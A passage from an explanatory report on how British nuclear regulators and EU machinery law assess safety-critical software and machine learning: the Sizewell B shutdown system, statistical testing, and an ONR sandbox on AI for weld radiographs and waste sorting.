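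Levy and Perl say the certificate does not cover explainability, fairness, resistance to deliberate attacks or the network's behaviour on inputs outside the agreed domain. They also concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system could be certified. Because gRoMA examines only images that the network already classifies correctly, its average also leaves out any pedestrian the network misses in the undisturbed image.

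For conditions outside the domain, such as extreme weather, one proposal is a monitor that detects the change and brings the vehicle to a safe state. The monitor is also a protective system, so someone has to show how often it fails on demand.

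## The computer-based shutdown system at the Sizewell B nuclear plant

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor in Suffolk, was the first reactor in Britain whose main shutdown system ran on software. Britain's nuclear regulators therefore had to decide how far to rely on a computer for protection long before anyone proposed using a neural network for such work. The system contained no machine learning. Programmers wrote all its rules, and engineers could read and check each one. Approval still took years of argument, and the regulators' requirements became the model for later computer systems in British nuclear plants.

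### Four channels and a hard-wired second system

The primary protection system monitors measurements such as the neutron flux in the core, the flow of coolant and the water level in the steam generators. When a measurement passes its limit, the system drops the control rods, which stop the chain reaction, and starts extra cooling. *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station* (Wilson) describes software that repeats a single loop at fixed intervals, in which it receives data, processes them, checks the results and activates the outputs. The programs are stored in memory chips. After a visit to the site, Virus Bulletin (1993) reported that operators could change calibrations but could not add code.

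The shutdown system has four channels working in parallel, and the reactor shuts down when any two of them call for it (Betts and Welbourne, 1992, *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications*). A fault in a single channel therefore can neither prevent a needed shutdown nor cause a false one. If each channel failed independently on one demand in 100, the reactor would miss a shutdown only when at least three failed together, which would happen about four times in a million demands. But this calculation works only for parts that break at random. If all four channels run the same program, a programming error that makes one channel fail will make the others fail too.

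Sizewell B also has a hard-wired secondary protection system that uses no computer. In June 1989 the energy minister, Michael Spicer, told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989).

### Why the second system lowered the claim for the software

*Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power*, by Welbourne, explains how reliable the reactor's protection must be. Welbourne had worked for NNC, an engineering company that helped Nuclear Electric, the plant's owner, assess the software. Many national regulators want radioactive releases of all kinds to happen less than about once in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators, can happen up to ten times a year. The protection may therefore fail on no more than about one demand in ten million.

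Welbourne thought that nobody could justify claiming a failure probability below about one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 for a single system, however well made, because a mistake in the requirements, a fire or an earthquake can disable all its channels at once. Two sufficiently different systems can reach the target together. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the Sizewell B targets as one failure in 1,000 demands for the computer and one in 10,000 for the hard-wired system. Their product is one in ten million. By the zero-failure formula, a computer working alone would have needed about 46 million failure-free tests to support that figure at 99% confidence, 10,000 times as many as for one in 1,000.

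The secondary system did not have to cover rare faults, for which the modest target was enough. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 years and the software fails on one demand in 1,000, the reactor goes unprotected once in ten million years.

Other countries divided the work differently. The table compares the Sizewell B targets with the claims for French and Canadian plants, as Welbourne understood them.

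| Plant | Computer-based system fails on | Second system fails on | Both fail, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizewell B | 1 demand in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (hard-wired) | 1 in 10 million |
| French 1,300-megawatt reactors | 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 in 100 (computer-based) | 1 in a million |
| Darlington, Canada | 1 demand in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 (computer-based) | 1 in 100 million |

The figures in the last column depend on the assumption that the two systems fail independently. Darlington has the best figure but perhaps the weakest grounds for it, because both its systems are computers, although their builders used different machines, languages and methods. Littlewood and colleagues considered very high reliability claims unbelievable if they assumed that two software systems fail completely independently. A hard-wired system cannot share a programming error with a computer, but the same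 earthquake or the same mistake about what the reactor needs could still affect both.

### The examination of the finished code

Nuclear Electric needed approval from the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, the predecessor of the ONR. Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that in March 1991 the government said the inspectorate would allow no fuel into the reactor until it had assessed the company's safety case. On 22 October the energy minister, David Heathcoat-Amory, said the inspectorate would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until Nuclear Electric had made an acceptable safety case, according to Hansard. The inspectorate wanted a robust demonstration of excellence in production, an independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive tests from the prototype through to production.

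The American company Westinghouse supplied the software, and much of the checking came after its programmers had written it. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) describes one part of this checking, static analysis, in which engineers work out from a program's text what it will do, without running it. At Sizewell B they used a tool called MALPAS.

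Reviewers also traced each requirement to the code that fulfilled it. They compared the contents of the memory chips with the programmers' source code, because the software that translates source code into the form stored on the chips can introduce errors. Welbourne quotes 250 person-years of effort for about 100,000 lines of code, or roughly two lines per person per working day.

For the dynamic tests, engineers fed the equipment simulated signals that changed over time as they would in a developing fault. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) set out a programme for the second half of 1992 on a representative set of the equipment, using a test rig built by Rolls-Royce and Associates. British regulators had learned from Darlington, where tests with a similar generator of random fault sequences produced about 10,000 successful shutdowns. At 95% confidence,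 that many tests without a failure supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about one in 3,300 demands. Darlington's claim of one in 10,000 therefore also depended on other evidence.

Independent checking of the Sizewell B software found no faults, according to *Search for the Unnecessary*, a 2002 letter by Courtois, Bloomfield and colleagues. They were responding to a magazine article that had called the checking too expensive because it found none. They argued that such checking is done mainly to gain justified confidence, and that finding no faults does not make it unnecessary.

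Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance that a program contains a serious fault, and the checks would find such a fault nine times in ten. A clean result lowers the estimate to about 9%. If the reviewer had started at 1%, the same checks would lower the estimate to 0.1%, and 250 person-years might be a lot of work for so small a reduction. The dispute is therefore largely about how much confidence a good development process justifies before anyone checks the product. Courtois and colleagues thought the link between process and product was poorly understood, which is a reason to check the product. Two of the four signatories worked for organisations that assess safety systems, but this argument does not depend on trusting them.

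The checks did not produce a measured failure probability. Littlewood and colleagues wrote in 1998 that nobody could demonstrate by prediction that a software-based system met its reliability target, and that no method of dynamic testing was well enough proven to establish the figure. Analysts could work out how reliable the software needed to be by putting higher and higher failure probabilities for it into the plant's risk analysis until the total risk became intolerable. Whether the software was that reliable remained a matter of judgement, based on how the makers had worked and what the independent checks had found.

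The inspectorate eventually gave its consent, and the plant has operated for about 30 years, according to Hudson (2024) in *A History and Proposed Development of the Sizewell B Level 2 PSA*. Even 30 years of operation provide little evidence for the figure of one in 1,000. If the reactor had needed an emergency shutdown three times a year and the computer had never failed, those 90 successful shutdowns would support an upper limit of only about 3% on the probability of failure each time.

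### Was the software too complex?

In June 1992 the government's advisory committee on nuclear safety formally raised concerns that software so complex would contain undetected design faults and that the secondary system did not cover every possible fault, as The Independent's *Doubts are voiced on Sizewell safety* (1992) reported. The inspectorate had also asked Nuclear Electric to consider extending the secondary system as a "prudent" measure. The company denied that the system was inadequate and said it would meet its legal duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. That duty allows an operator to stop once the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

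The British Computer Society followed with an open letter in January 1993. *Doubts raised over safety at Sizewell* (Wilkie, 1993) reports that the society's specialists called it "unsatisfactory" to depend on every item in a 100,000-line program. They also found gaps in the demonstration that the program met its specification, which implied that errors might remain. They suggested upgrading the secondary system. Roy White, Nuclear Electric's manager for control and instrumentation, replied that the safety case did not depend on the software working perfectly.

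In March the minister Tim Eggar said that the inspectorate saw no safety issue in the letter that it was not already addressing, and that Nuclear Electric planned no changes (Hansard, 1993). By then his officials had answered about 300 pre-printed postcards on the subject (Hansard, 1993).

White's answer is a good one for common faults, because the hard-wired system backed up the computer. Rare faults had no such backup, so the safety case needed the software to work, but only 999 times in 1,000. A program with errors can do that if the errors seldom matter. The critics were right that nobody could show the program to be free of errors, and Littlewood and colleagues later wrote that engineers must assume design faults even in surprisingly small programs. The critics' objection is stronger against the figure of one in 1,000, because inspectors had no direct measurement to support it and complexity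 makes such a judgement harder to trust.

British regulators have since partly accepted the critics' position. Under ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2008), a guide for inspectors, plant operators have to justify using a computer for protection at all, because its complexity makes safety hard to demonstrate. Where a plant needs two different protection systems, no more than one should ideally be computer-based.

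### Production excellence and independent confidence building

The 2008 guide turns the Sizewell B requirements into a general procedure and cites two accounts of that case as precedents. Inspectors start by assuming that a plant should not rely on a complex system to fail less often than about once in ten demands. An operator that wants to claim greater reliability has to supply two separate bodies of evidence. Even then, the ONR considered one failure in 10,000 demands the best claim that could be justified unless software engineering improved.

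The maker has to demonstrate production excellence, from the first specification to the working system. This means following current standards for safety software, running a quality assurance programme and testing the system's every function. People who took no part in the specification or design must check the product before it goes to the site. After installation, people from outside the maker's team must devise a test of the system and plant together. If inspectors find a weakness in the process, the maker has to compensate with measures that target it, such as extra module tests.

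The licensee, the company that holds the site's nuclear licence, is responsible for independent confidence-building measures. Its own independent staff or an outside team have to examine the complete software, preferably with methods different from the maker's, and assess the maker's test programme. These reviewers need managerial and financial independence and a route to the licensee's main board. They should work on the finished product, after the maker has completed its own checks, so that their findings do not become part of the ordinary correction of drafts.

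If the independent team finds a significant number of errors, those errors are evidence that the maker's process was poor. Besides having them corrected, the licensee has to search for similar errors elsewhere, restore confidence in the process and then repeat enough of the independent checks on the corrected software. The maker therefore cannot use the independent team as a last round of debugging.

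Inspectors can ask less of one body of evidence when the other is strong, but both have to be sound. A weakness of this approach is that no formula converts the two into a failure probability. Statistical testing fills part of this gap. According to the guide, about 50,000 tests without a failure are needed to support a failure probability of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

### Statistical testing at Dungeness B

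EDF Energy, which took over Britain's operating reactors, used statistical testing when it replaced an obsolete data processing system at Dungeness B, an older gas-cooled plant in Kent. The replacement displays alarms to operators and does not need to be as reliable as a shutdown system. *Application of Statistical Testing to the Data Processing and Control System* (Gough and Kuball, 2014) describes how EDF's engineers tried to show that the new system's more critical parts failed on fewer than one demand in 100. The engineers ran 395 tests without a failure, which gives just over 98% confidence in that claim.

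The tests take more work than their number suggests. *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety* (Kuball, 2024) explains that engineers first model the conditions in which the equipment will operate and then draw tests at random from that model. The mixture of cases has to stay realistic for the zero-failure bound to hold, so a statistical tester cannot pick cases because they seem likely to expose a fault, as a conventional test engineer would.

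Such tests find faults that earlier checks have missed. Kuball describes a device that should raise an alarm when a strain reading changes by more than 60 units in seven seconds. It had already passed an assessment, but in the new tests it sometimes failed to raise the alarm when the change was only just fast enough to require one. The engineers found that the device rounded its time setting down to the nearest five seconds, an undocumented feature. A reading that rises steadily by 60 units in seven seconds rises by only 43 in five, too little to trigger the alarm. EDF changed the settings and ran more than 3,000 new tests, all without failure.

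The fault was in how the engineers had set up the device, which a certificate for the device would not have covered. Even a perfect analysis of its code might not have revealed the fault, because the code may have been doing exactly what its makers intended. This is a strong argument for testing equipment in the configuration the plant will use. Such testing need not be too expensive for small devices. EDF spent about £50,000 to £70,000 testing a set of motor protection relays.

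### Design acceptance, site licence and consent

British regulators examine new reactor designs years before the final software exists and can be statistically tested. In a generic design assessment, the ONR judges a design that a vendor might build on any suitable British site. If satisfied, it issues a design acceptance confirmation, which does not permit anyone to build or run a reactor.

A company that wants to operate a nuclear plant needs a nuclear site licence, which names the site and makes the company the duty holder. Littlewood and colleagues explain that the licence conditions allow the regulator to demand documents for approval, to require its consent before construction or operation enters a new phase, and to order specific actions. Consent removes a legal barrier, but the licensee still decides whether its plant is ready.

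The review of the UK EPR, a reactor offered by the French companies EDF and AREVA, shows that a design assessment can leave much unresolved. According to the regulator, the ONR, the companies addressed significant concerns about the original architecture by reducing the reliability they claimed for the computer-based systems and adding a non-computerised safety system. Sizewell B had used much the same solution. The ONR said it would not agree to safety-related construction until further issues were resolved, including whether the new system was different enough from the computer-based ones and whether the combined reliability figures were justified.

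EDF and AREVA proposed 5,000 statistical tests on the real equipment and offered to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as a research activity. In *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the regulator, ONR, held to its expectation of 50,000. If every test passes, 5,000 tests show with 99% confidence that the system fails at most about once in 1,100 demands, and 50,000 show that it fails at most about once in 10,900. The companies also had to define the static analysis and decide how to check the compiler, possibly with the kind of comparison engineers had made at Sizewell B. At this stage they had to give the regulator a credible plan for the tests, because there was no final software to run them on.

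Two other design reviews also left work unfinished, so neither decision certified a finished shutdown system. According to the ONR, Westinghouse's AP1000 received an interim acceptance with 51 issues attached, including one about the difference between its two protection systems. For the UK HPR1000, a Chinese design, the ONR accepted a programme of work to correct significant shortfalls in the production excellence of the computer platform.

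EDF is now building two EPRs at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. EDF's 2017 plans included 50,000 tests on the final software release, according to the University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*. In March 2024, more than a decade after the main design review, engineers in Erlangen, Germany, were still running functional tests on the first version of the protection system, and it was the second version that was to be delivered, according to an inspection report by the ONR (2024). The non-computerised system was also still at its supplier, where engineers were using one version to rehearse the factory acceptance tests for the next, according to another inspection report by the ONR (2024).

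## AI for weld inspection and waste sorting in UK nuclear plants

NNB Generation Company, which is building Hinkley Point C, and Rolls-Royce Submarines, which makes reactors for the Royal Navy, are interested in using machine learning to look for defects in X-ray images of welds. Sellafield Limited and Nuclear Restoration Services, which clean up old nuclear sites, want similar technology to help them handle radioactive waste. From September 2025 to March 2026, the ONR and three other regulators worked through these ideas with the four companies in a regulatory sandbox, which gives companies advice on a proposal before they apply for approval.

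According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the participants met in online workshops and then spent a full day in person on each use. They drafted parts of mock safety cases around three claims: the makers have defined the system's requirements well enough, the system meets them at the start, and it will keep meeting them. For each claim, they asked what evidence an operator would need and whether it was likely to exist. The proposed systems were all fairly simple for machine learning. Each learns a narrow task from labelled examples and stays fixed after training.

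### Sorting weld radiographs

Radiographers examine pictures of welds for flaws such as pores, wormholes (long gas cavities) and lack of fusion, where the metal has not joined. A weld that leaks could release radioactive material. In the proposed system, one AI component would separate radiographs with defects from those without. A second would then decide which defects are acceptable and which are "actionable", meaning someone has to deal with them. A qualified radiographer would look at every radiograph with an actionable defect, but only an occasional sample of those the AI had cleared. The participants roughly estimated the benefit at £20 million for a typical new power station.

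The target is a 90% probability of detecting an actionable defect, at 95% confidence, which the ONR describes as the current industry standard. Aerospace inspectors often have to meet the same standard. *Data Points*, an explanation from the American standards organisation ASTM, describes a test in which an inspector has 29 separate chances to find a crack of a given size and must succeed every time. The zero-failure formula also gives 29, because someone who finds exactly 90% of cracks has a 4.7% chance of finding 29 in a row, just under the permitted 5%, but a 5.2% chance of finding 28 in a row.

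A longer test can allow some misses. The table shows three results that would meet the target, along with the chance that a good system, with a true detection rate of 97%, would pass each test.

| Result | Share found | Lowest detection rate compatible with the result, 95% confidence | Chance that a 97% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 of 29 | 100% | 90.2% | 41% |
| 45 of 46 | 97.8% | 90.1% | 60% |
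| 59 of 61 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 72% |

With any of the three results, the system could still miss almost one actionable defect in ten, so the perfect score is no stronger as evidence than the other two. A good system is more likely to pass the longer tests.

The company has to choose the length of the test before testing starts. ASTM describes a common practice in which an inspector who misses one of the first 29 cracks gets 17 more, and passes by finding all of those. With this second chance, an inspector who finds only 90% of cracks has a 7.2% chance of passing, so the whole procedure gives about 93% confidence. If the company also extended the test to 61 cracks after a second miss, the chance of passing would rise to 9%.

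Even a properly run test supports only a modest claim. Iowa State University's *Reliably Detected Flaw Size* compares the standard with the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and concludes that a single inspection can contribute only about a factor of ten towards meeting that limit. Good welding and other protection must provide the rest.

The weld system has two components, and both must find a defect for it to reach the radiographer. If each found 90% of the defects put before it and their errors were independent, the pair would find only 81%. For the pair to find 90%, each would need to find about 95%, and showing that would take 59 tests of each component without a miss. Testing the pair as one system would be simpler.

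### Too few defects to test with

Finding 29 suitable defects is difficult because nuclear manufacturers make few bad welds. The ONR suggests that developers consider early whether they can use artificial images or data from other applications.

NASA has the same difficulty. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, 2021) offers a method that needs fewer flawed specimens, but it works only for instruments whose signal varies with the size of the flaw, such as ultrasonic probes. An AI that only sorts films into two categories gives no such signal. Some networks also produce a confidence score, but Adelard found little evidence that these scores match the chance of being right and advised operators not to rely on them. The weld system would therefore probably need the full 29 flawed specimens.

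The test set would need 29 flaws for each kind of defect, because ASTM stresses that all 29 must be of the same type and size, since larger flaws are easier to find. If a test set contained 27 pores and two cases of lack of fusion, a perfect score would support only the claim that the system finds at least 22% of lack-of-fusion defects. A developer also can't reach 29 by adding obvious flaws. Guidance on the website of AFGROW, a program for predicting crack growth, explains that adding many very large cracks to a test reveals almost nothing about detection of the sizes that inspectors sometimes miss.

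Another gap is that the developers train and test their models on images of each defect type, without any "normal" images of sound welds. As Koshti and colleagues point out, an inspector who calls everything a flaw will detect 100% of flaws. A weld system that flagged every film would likewise score 29 out of 29, without reducing inspectors' workload. NASA therefore also requires an estimate of the false-call rate, and the guidebook's examples use a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. To meet that limit by counting false alarms, the developers would need to test 299 sound welds without one. Sound welds are plentiful, so they could close this gap fairly easily.

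### What a sample of cleared films can catch

Suppose a project produces 10,000 radiographs, of which 100 show an actionable defect, and the AI finds 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the sound welds, so the radiographer has about 190 films to read and the AI clears the other 9,800 or so. Ten of the cleared films show an actionable defect. If the radiographer samples 5% of the cleared films, or about 490, the sample will include an average of 0.5 films with a missed defect, and there is a 60% chance that it will include none.

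Sampling at this rate therefore does little to catch individual defects and is slow to reveal that the AI has got worse. If detection fell from 90% to 70%, the same sample would contain an average of 1.5 missed defects instead of 0.5, a difference that could easily be chance. The radiographer would also have to stay alert through hundreds of films that show almost no defects. The ONR expects safety cases to consider whether staff who rely on AI will keep their skills.

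Human radiographers also miss defects, so an AI that finds 90% may be no worse than current practice. The companies could instead have a radiographer read every film as well. If the radiographer also found 90% of defects, and the two made independent mistakes, together they would miss only 1%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because faint defects are hard for both to find. This arrangement would improve safety but save no reading time, whereas the proposed one saves time by making the AI the only reader of most films. The ONR notes that missed defects need some other protection, such as closer supervision. It describes the weld system as one of several independent layers that would all have to fail before harm occurred, but does not specify the others.

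### Sludge and mixed waste

One waste proposal concerns radioactive sludge, which operators load into storage skips. How far they can fill a skip depends on how runny the sludge is. A camera would film drops of sludge, a neural network would trace the outline of each drop, and established formulas would turn the change in shape into an estimate of the sludge's strength. The system would then advise how full to make the skip, and qualified staff would decide. Sellafield puts the potential saving at £100 million to £500 million.

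The preliminary target is to characterise at least two of every three drops correctly. This is sensible because if two of three estimates are close to the truth, the middle one is too, so an operator can use the middle estimate without knowing which one was wrong. But the target does not specify how often a set of three must meet it, or with what confidence. If each drop has an 80% chance of a correct result and errors are independent, about 90% of sets will meet the target. Errors may not be independent, however, because a dirty lens could spoil all three results. The developers had not yet assembled the training data when the trial ended, and will probably produce it by dropping materials of known properties in a test rig. They will then have to show that real sludge behaves like those materials.

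The staff who make the final decision are a safeguard only if they can tell when the estimate is wrong. An experienced operator might notice that sludge on the screen looks thinner than estimated. Adelard warns that organisations sometimes involve a person mainly to take the blame for errors that the person has little means of spotting.

The other waste proposal would replace a manual step with an AI that picks out particular items by sight. This would help separate intermediate-level waste from low-level waste, which is less radioactive and needs less protection. A gamma detector, which contains no AI, would then check the radioactivity of the items the AI picked out. The present process combines careful human inspection with gamma checks and has sent no items to the wrong category. The companies want to keep that record while working faster, but the AI currently detects only about 80% of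 the items.

Of 100 items that the AI should pick out, it finds 80, and the gamma detector checks those. The ONR describes no such check on the 20 that the AI misses. How much this matters depends on which items the AI is meant to pick out. If it removes low-level items from intermediate-level waste, a missed item only takes up expensive storage space, and the gamma check covers the dangerous error, a highly radioactive item that the AI has misclassified as harmless. If it removes intermediate-level items from low-level waste, the 20 missed items could go to a site not meant for them, and the gamma check would not prevent this because it covers only the other 80.

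Scanning all the remaining waste would help. A detector that missed one item in 100 would let through 0.2 of the 20 on average, if its failures were unrelated to the AI's. They might be related, because scrap metal on top of an item hides it from the camera and partly shields it from the detector. Even 3,000 items sorted without a mistake would support only the claim that the error rate is below one in 1,000, not that it matches the present record of zero.

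The ONR suggests operators begin with strict controls and relax them as they learn how often the AI makes mistakes. For instance, staff could re-sort everything by hand during the first months and count what the AI missed. This only works if the company has designed the building and equipment so that it can change the controls later.

### Why each new use needs its own assessment

The four companies would like to share what they develop. The ONR says a system moved to a new application needs a fresh assessment of its safety case, though general lessons can speed up the work. A model that detects defects in submarine welds well may do worse at Hinkley Point C, where the thickness of the steel, the X-ray equipment or the mix of defects may differ. Those conditions are part of the model's operating domain, and the 29 detections are evidence of its performance only within that domain.

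Trained models can also give correct answers for reasons that do not apply to new data. Adelard describes how a model meant to find anomalies in medical scans could learn to recognise the hospital name printed on the image, if most of the positive examples came from one hospital. Weld radiographs also carry identification marks, and a model that had learned to rely on them would pass tests on films from the same source but fail on films from other sources.

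The ONR does not think every change within an application requires complete revalidation, and wants operators to judge the impact of each. Adelard is stricter about the model itself. As with the press camera, any retraining is likely to require validating the whole model again, even if only the order of the training examples has changed. The two positions are compatible because many changes, such as a new screen for the radiographer, do not alter the model.

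### What the ONR concluded

Based on the limited information available in the workshops, the ONR found "no fundamental reasons" why the approach of the proposed concepts would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. It added that whether any of the systems can meet the safety requirements will depend on the detailed design, the setting and the degree of assurance built in.

This conclusion is weak, partly because British nuclear law mostly sets goals, such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable, and lets operators choose how to meet them. Such law rules out very few technologies in principle, so a technology's compatibility with it is little evidence that a particular machine is safe enough.

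The ONR also said that its report is not a formal regulatory position. An independent regulatory team will make any later decisions on permission or compliance under the usual policies. NNB therefore cannot cite the trial as evidence that its weld system works or as permission to use it, but NNB can reasonably cite the trial to its own board as a reason to fund the next stage of development.

ONR (2026) made a stronger claim when announcing the results than the report did. It said the project had shown that operators could safely adopt more kinds of AI than they had first proposed, without any change to the rules. Seven months of workshops on mock safety cases could not demonstrate that, so the report's more cautious wording is more reliable.

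### A route through non-AI protection

The ONR-commissioned research by Adelard, published the same spring, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about AI on its own. According to the ONR's summary, researchers have so far found no suitable way to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences. Except in the simplest applications, Adelard considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software.

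This is consistent with the result of the trial, which concerned the rules. Adelard asked what evidence an operator could produce to satisfy those rules, and concluded that the operator should not rely on the AI component alone. The operator has to show either that the system can tolerate the AI's errors or that something else will detect them in time and bring the plant to a safe state. The benefit must also justify the remaining risk.

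Adelard's companion route map distinguishes two kinds of conventional protection. A guard puts hard limits on what the AI can do, and a monitor checks its decisions and intervenes. For the sludge system, a guard might be a maximum filling level that applies whatever the AI advises. The gamma detector is a monitor for any waste that passes through it. For the welds, an ultrasonic examination or a pressure test might find some of the defects the AI missed.

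Adelard rates the risk of deployment as high where a failure would significantly affect a safety function and go unnoticed, and as medium where conventional monitors or people would detect it. If the AI wrongly clears a radiograph, the error is hard to notice because the film looks like any other cleared film, whereas a film it wrongly flags goes straight to a radiographer.

The ONR sees indications that operators may be able to demonstrate adequate safety in some applications by designing the whole system suitably. However, Adelard acknowledges that an AI loses its advantage over conventional equipment if the restrictions around it are too tight. For example, a waste-sorting AI would save no time if someone had to check every decision manually.

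Adelard proposes starting with uses that pose minimal safety risk, moving on to those that conventional protection can contain, and attempting safety-critical ones last. It judged the British nuclear industry to be early in the first of three phases, identifying gaps. It places the first acceptance of AI for undemanding safety roles in the second phase, one to five years away, and critical systems in the third, three to ten years away. It says the pace will depend on how much the industry wants the technology.

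### Advice from the body that will later decide

Regulators who help shape a proposal in the sandbox may find it hard to reject later. The trial gives some grounds for this concern. Its first stated aim was to accelerate the deployment of machine learning in nuclear installations, and the ONR listed regulators' increased confidence in the companies' approaches as one of the benefits. The ONR also consulted the companies on the report, although they had time for only limited input.

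Political pressure points the same way. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce criticised delay and cost, and found that "a tendency towards caution had taken hold", in the words of an ONR article reprinted by nuclear-news. In September 2026 the ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers how they were speeding up licensing (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026).

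But a regulator that refused to talk to companies before they applied would also face problems. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* says that when the ONR and the Environment Agency ran an earlier pilot in 2023, they reported little established good practice for AI to use as a benchmark. Without these discussions, inspectors with no experience of such systems would have to learn on the first real application, and might be too lenient or too strict. Early discussion can also expose a weakness, such as a test set without sound welds, while it is still easy to correct.

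The separate team addresses part of the worry well, because inspectors who gave no advice have no earlier opinion to defend. They can ask to see the test results and find out what happens to the films that nobody reads. The ONR promises this independence but doesn't describe how it will choose the team or whether the team will report to different managers. Few people understand both AI and nuclear safety, so the ONR may struggle to find enough who took no part in the trial. It also sensibly plans to share the lessons of the trial with its staff, but the team may then start with the same view of which risks matter as those who took part.

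Funding could become a bigger difficulty. A government fund paid for this trial, and the ONR found that competing for such grants restricts when it can run another. One option it is considering is for industry to pay for future sandboxes. Companies would then fund the advice they receive from their own regulator, making it more important that a separate team makes the final decision.

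## AI safety components in machinery under EU law

British nuclear regulators judge one plant at a time, but EU law lets a company that makes safety equipment for factories sell the same device to thousands of customers after a single assessment. From 20 January 2027, the rules for that assessment come from *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and has a category for safety components that use machine learning.

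The press camera would be a safety component under this law. The term covers any part, including pure software, that a company sells separately, that performs a safety function, and whose failure would endanger people. The machine must also be able to work without the part, as a press can stamp brackets without the camera.

### The wording of Annex I

Manufacturers may assess most machinery themselves, but six high-risk categories in Part A of the Regulation's Annex I need an outside assessor, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Four are mechanical, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools. Point 5 covers "Safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring ...". Point 6 covers systems of the same kind that a manufacturer builds into a machine and does not sell separately. Under point 6, the outside assessment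 applies "in respect only of those systems", so the rest of the machine follows the rules that would otherwise apply to it.

The European Union reserves Part A for products that have a serious inherent risk and meet at least one further condition, such as uncertain methods for assessing a new technology's risks or a lack of harmonised standards covering the product. A European standards organisation writes harmonised standards at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Once the Commission has listed a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products built to it meet the legal requirements it covers. Machine learning currently meets both of these conditions for Part A. If that changes, the Commission can move the category to Part B, which has looser rules.

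### Does a frozen model count?

Neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act defines "self-evolving behaviour", as Locherer and colleagues point out. Most networks in use, like the one in the press camera, learn during training and then stay fixed. Some products need an outside assessor only if such a fixed model counts as "self-evolving".

The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that frozen models count, because the unpredictability that worries regulators comes from the system having learned its behaviour and remains when learning stops. Intertek would earn fees from this reading, and it cites "expert interpretations" without naming any experts.

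The wording of the Regulation, however, suggests that a frozen model does not have self-evolving behaviour. Elsewhere, the Regulation requires manufacturers to consider hazards that may arise later in a product's life from the "intended evolution" of its self-evolving behaviour. A frozen model has no intended evolution because its behaviour, although it evolved earlier, no longer changes.

The law's purpose supports Intertek's conclusion more than the law's wording does. The methods for assessing risk are about as uncertain for a frozen network as for one that keeps learning. The Regulation also forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules during a learning phase if they could lead to a hazardous situation. Few manufacturers could show that a safety device meets this rule if it keeps learning while in use. If point 5 covered only those devices, it would apply to almost nothing.

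If frozen models count, the maker of the press camera must use a notified body. If they don't, the camera belongs in Part B, which includes "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". The maker of a Part B product may declare conformity without an outside assessor, but only after fully applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Machinery Expert Group, which advises the Commission, confirms in draft minutes (2026) that a notified body is otherwise obligatory. No harmonised standard yet covers AI in machinery, so the camera needs a notified body on either reading, and the dispute will matter for this product only once a suitable standard appears.

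Whether frozen models count already matters for products outside Part B. Suppose a company trains a network to monitor the load on a crane and stop the hoist before the load becomes dangerous. The Regulation lists monitoring devices for lifting machinery as safety components but does not include them in Part B. If frozen models don't count, the company can assess its own network without outside review, unless the device qualifies as a "logic unit", which is a Part B category.

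Official guidance may settle the question in practice, although it cannot bind a court. *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026), from the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery, includes a sheet on points 5 and 6. That sheet had reached its second revision by May 2026. The Commission's guide to the whole Regulation was due in the last quarter of 2026, according to IBF Solutions, a company that advises machine builders on CE marking. IBF Solutions also reports that four European industry associations, including those for construction equipment and machine tools, asked for points 5 and 6 to apply later. The amendments of July 2026 left both points unchanged.

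### Three routes through a notified body

Whichever route it takes, the manufacturer first prepares the technical documentation, which contains the risk assessment, drawings, test results and instructions. If sensor data control safety operations, the documentation also describes, where appropriate, the system's limitations, its data, and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated the system. The manufacturer then chooses a notified body and one of the three procedures the European Union allows for Part A products.

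EU type-examination (module B) is the natural choice for a camera made in series. The notified body reads the documentation, examines a specimen that represents the planned production and carries out tests. If the design meets the requirements, the body issues a certificate that identifies the type, states any conditions and is valid for at most five years. Otherwise, it must refuse and give detailed reasons.

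Module C covers how the company will keep later units identical to the specimen, so the examiners do not have to consider this. Under module C, the manufacturer controls its own production and declares, on its sole responsibility, that its products match the certified type and meet the legal requirements. It may then sell any number of them. The network itself is easy to reproduce exactly because a computer can copy a file without changes, but lenses and sensors still vary.

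The manufacturer must tell the notified body about any modification that may affect conformity, and the body must approve it as an addition to the certificate. A network retrained to cope with grey gloves would need this approval.

Under full quality assurance (module H), the notified body mainly assesses the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, building, inspecting and testing products. The audit team, which includes at least one person with experience of the technology, visits the premises and reviews the documentation for one model in each product category. After approval, the body audits the manufacturer periodically and may also make unannounced visits and test products. The manufacturer declares on its sole responsibility that its products meet the requirements, and may sell any model that the approved system covers.

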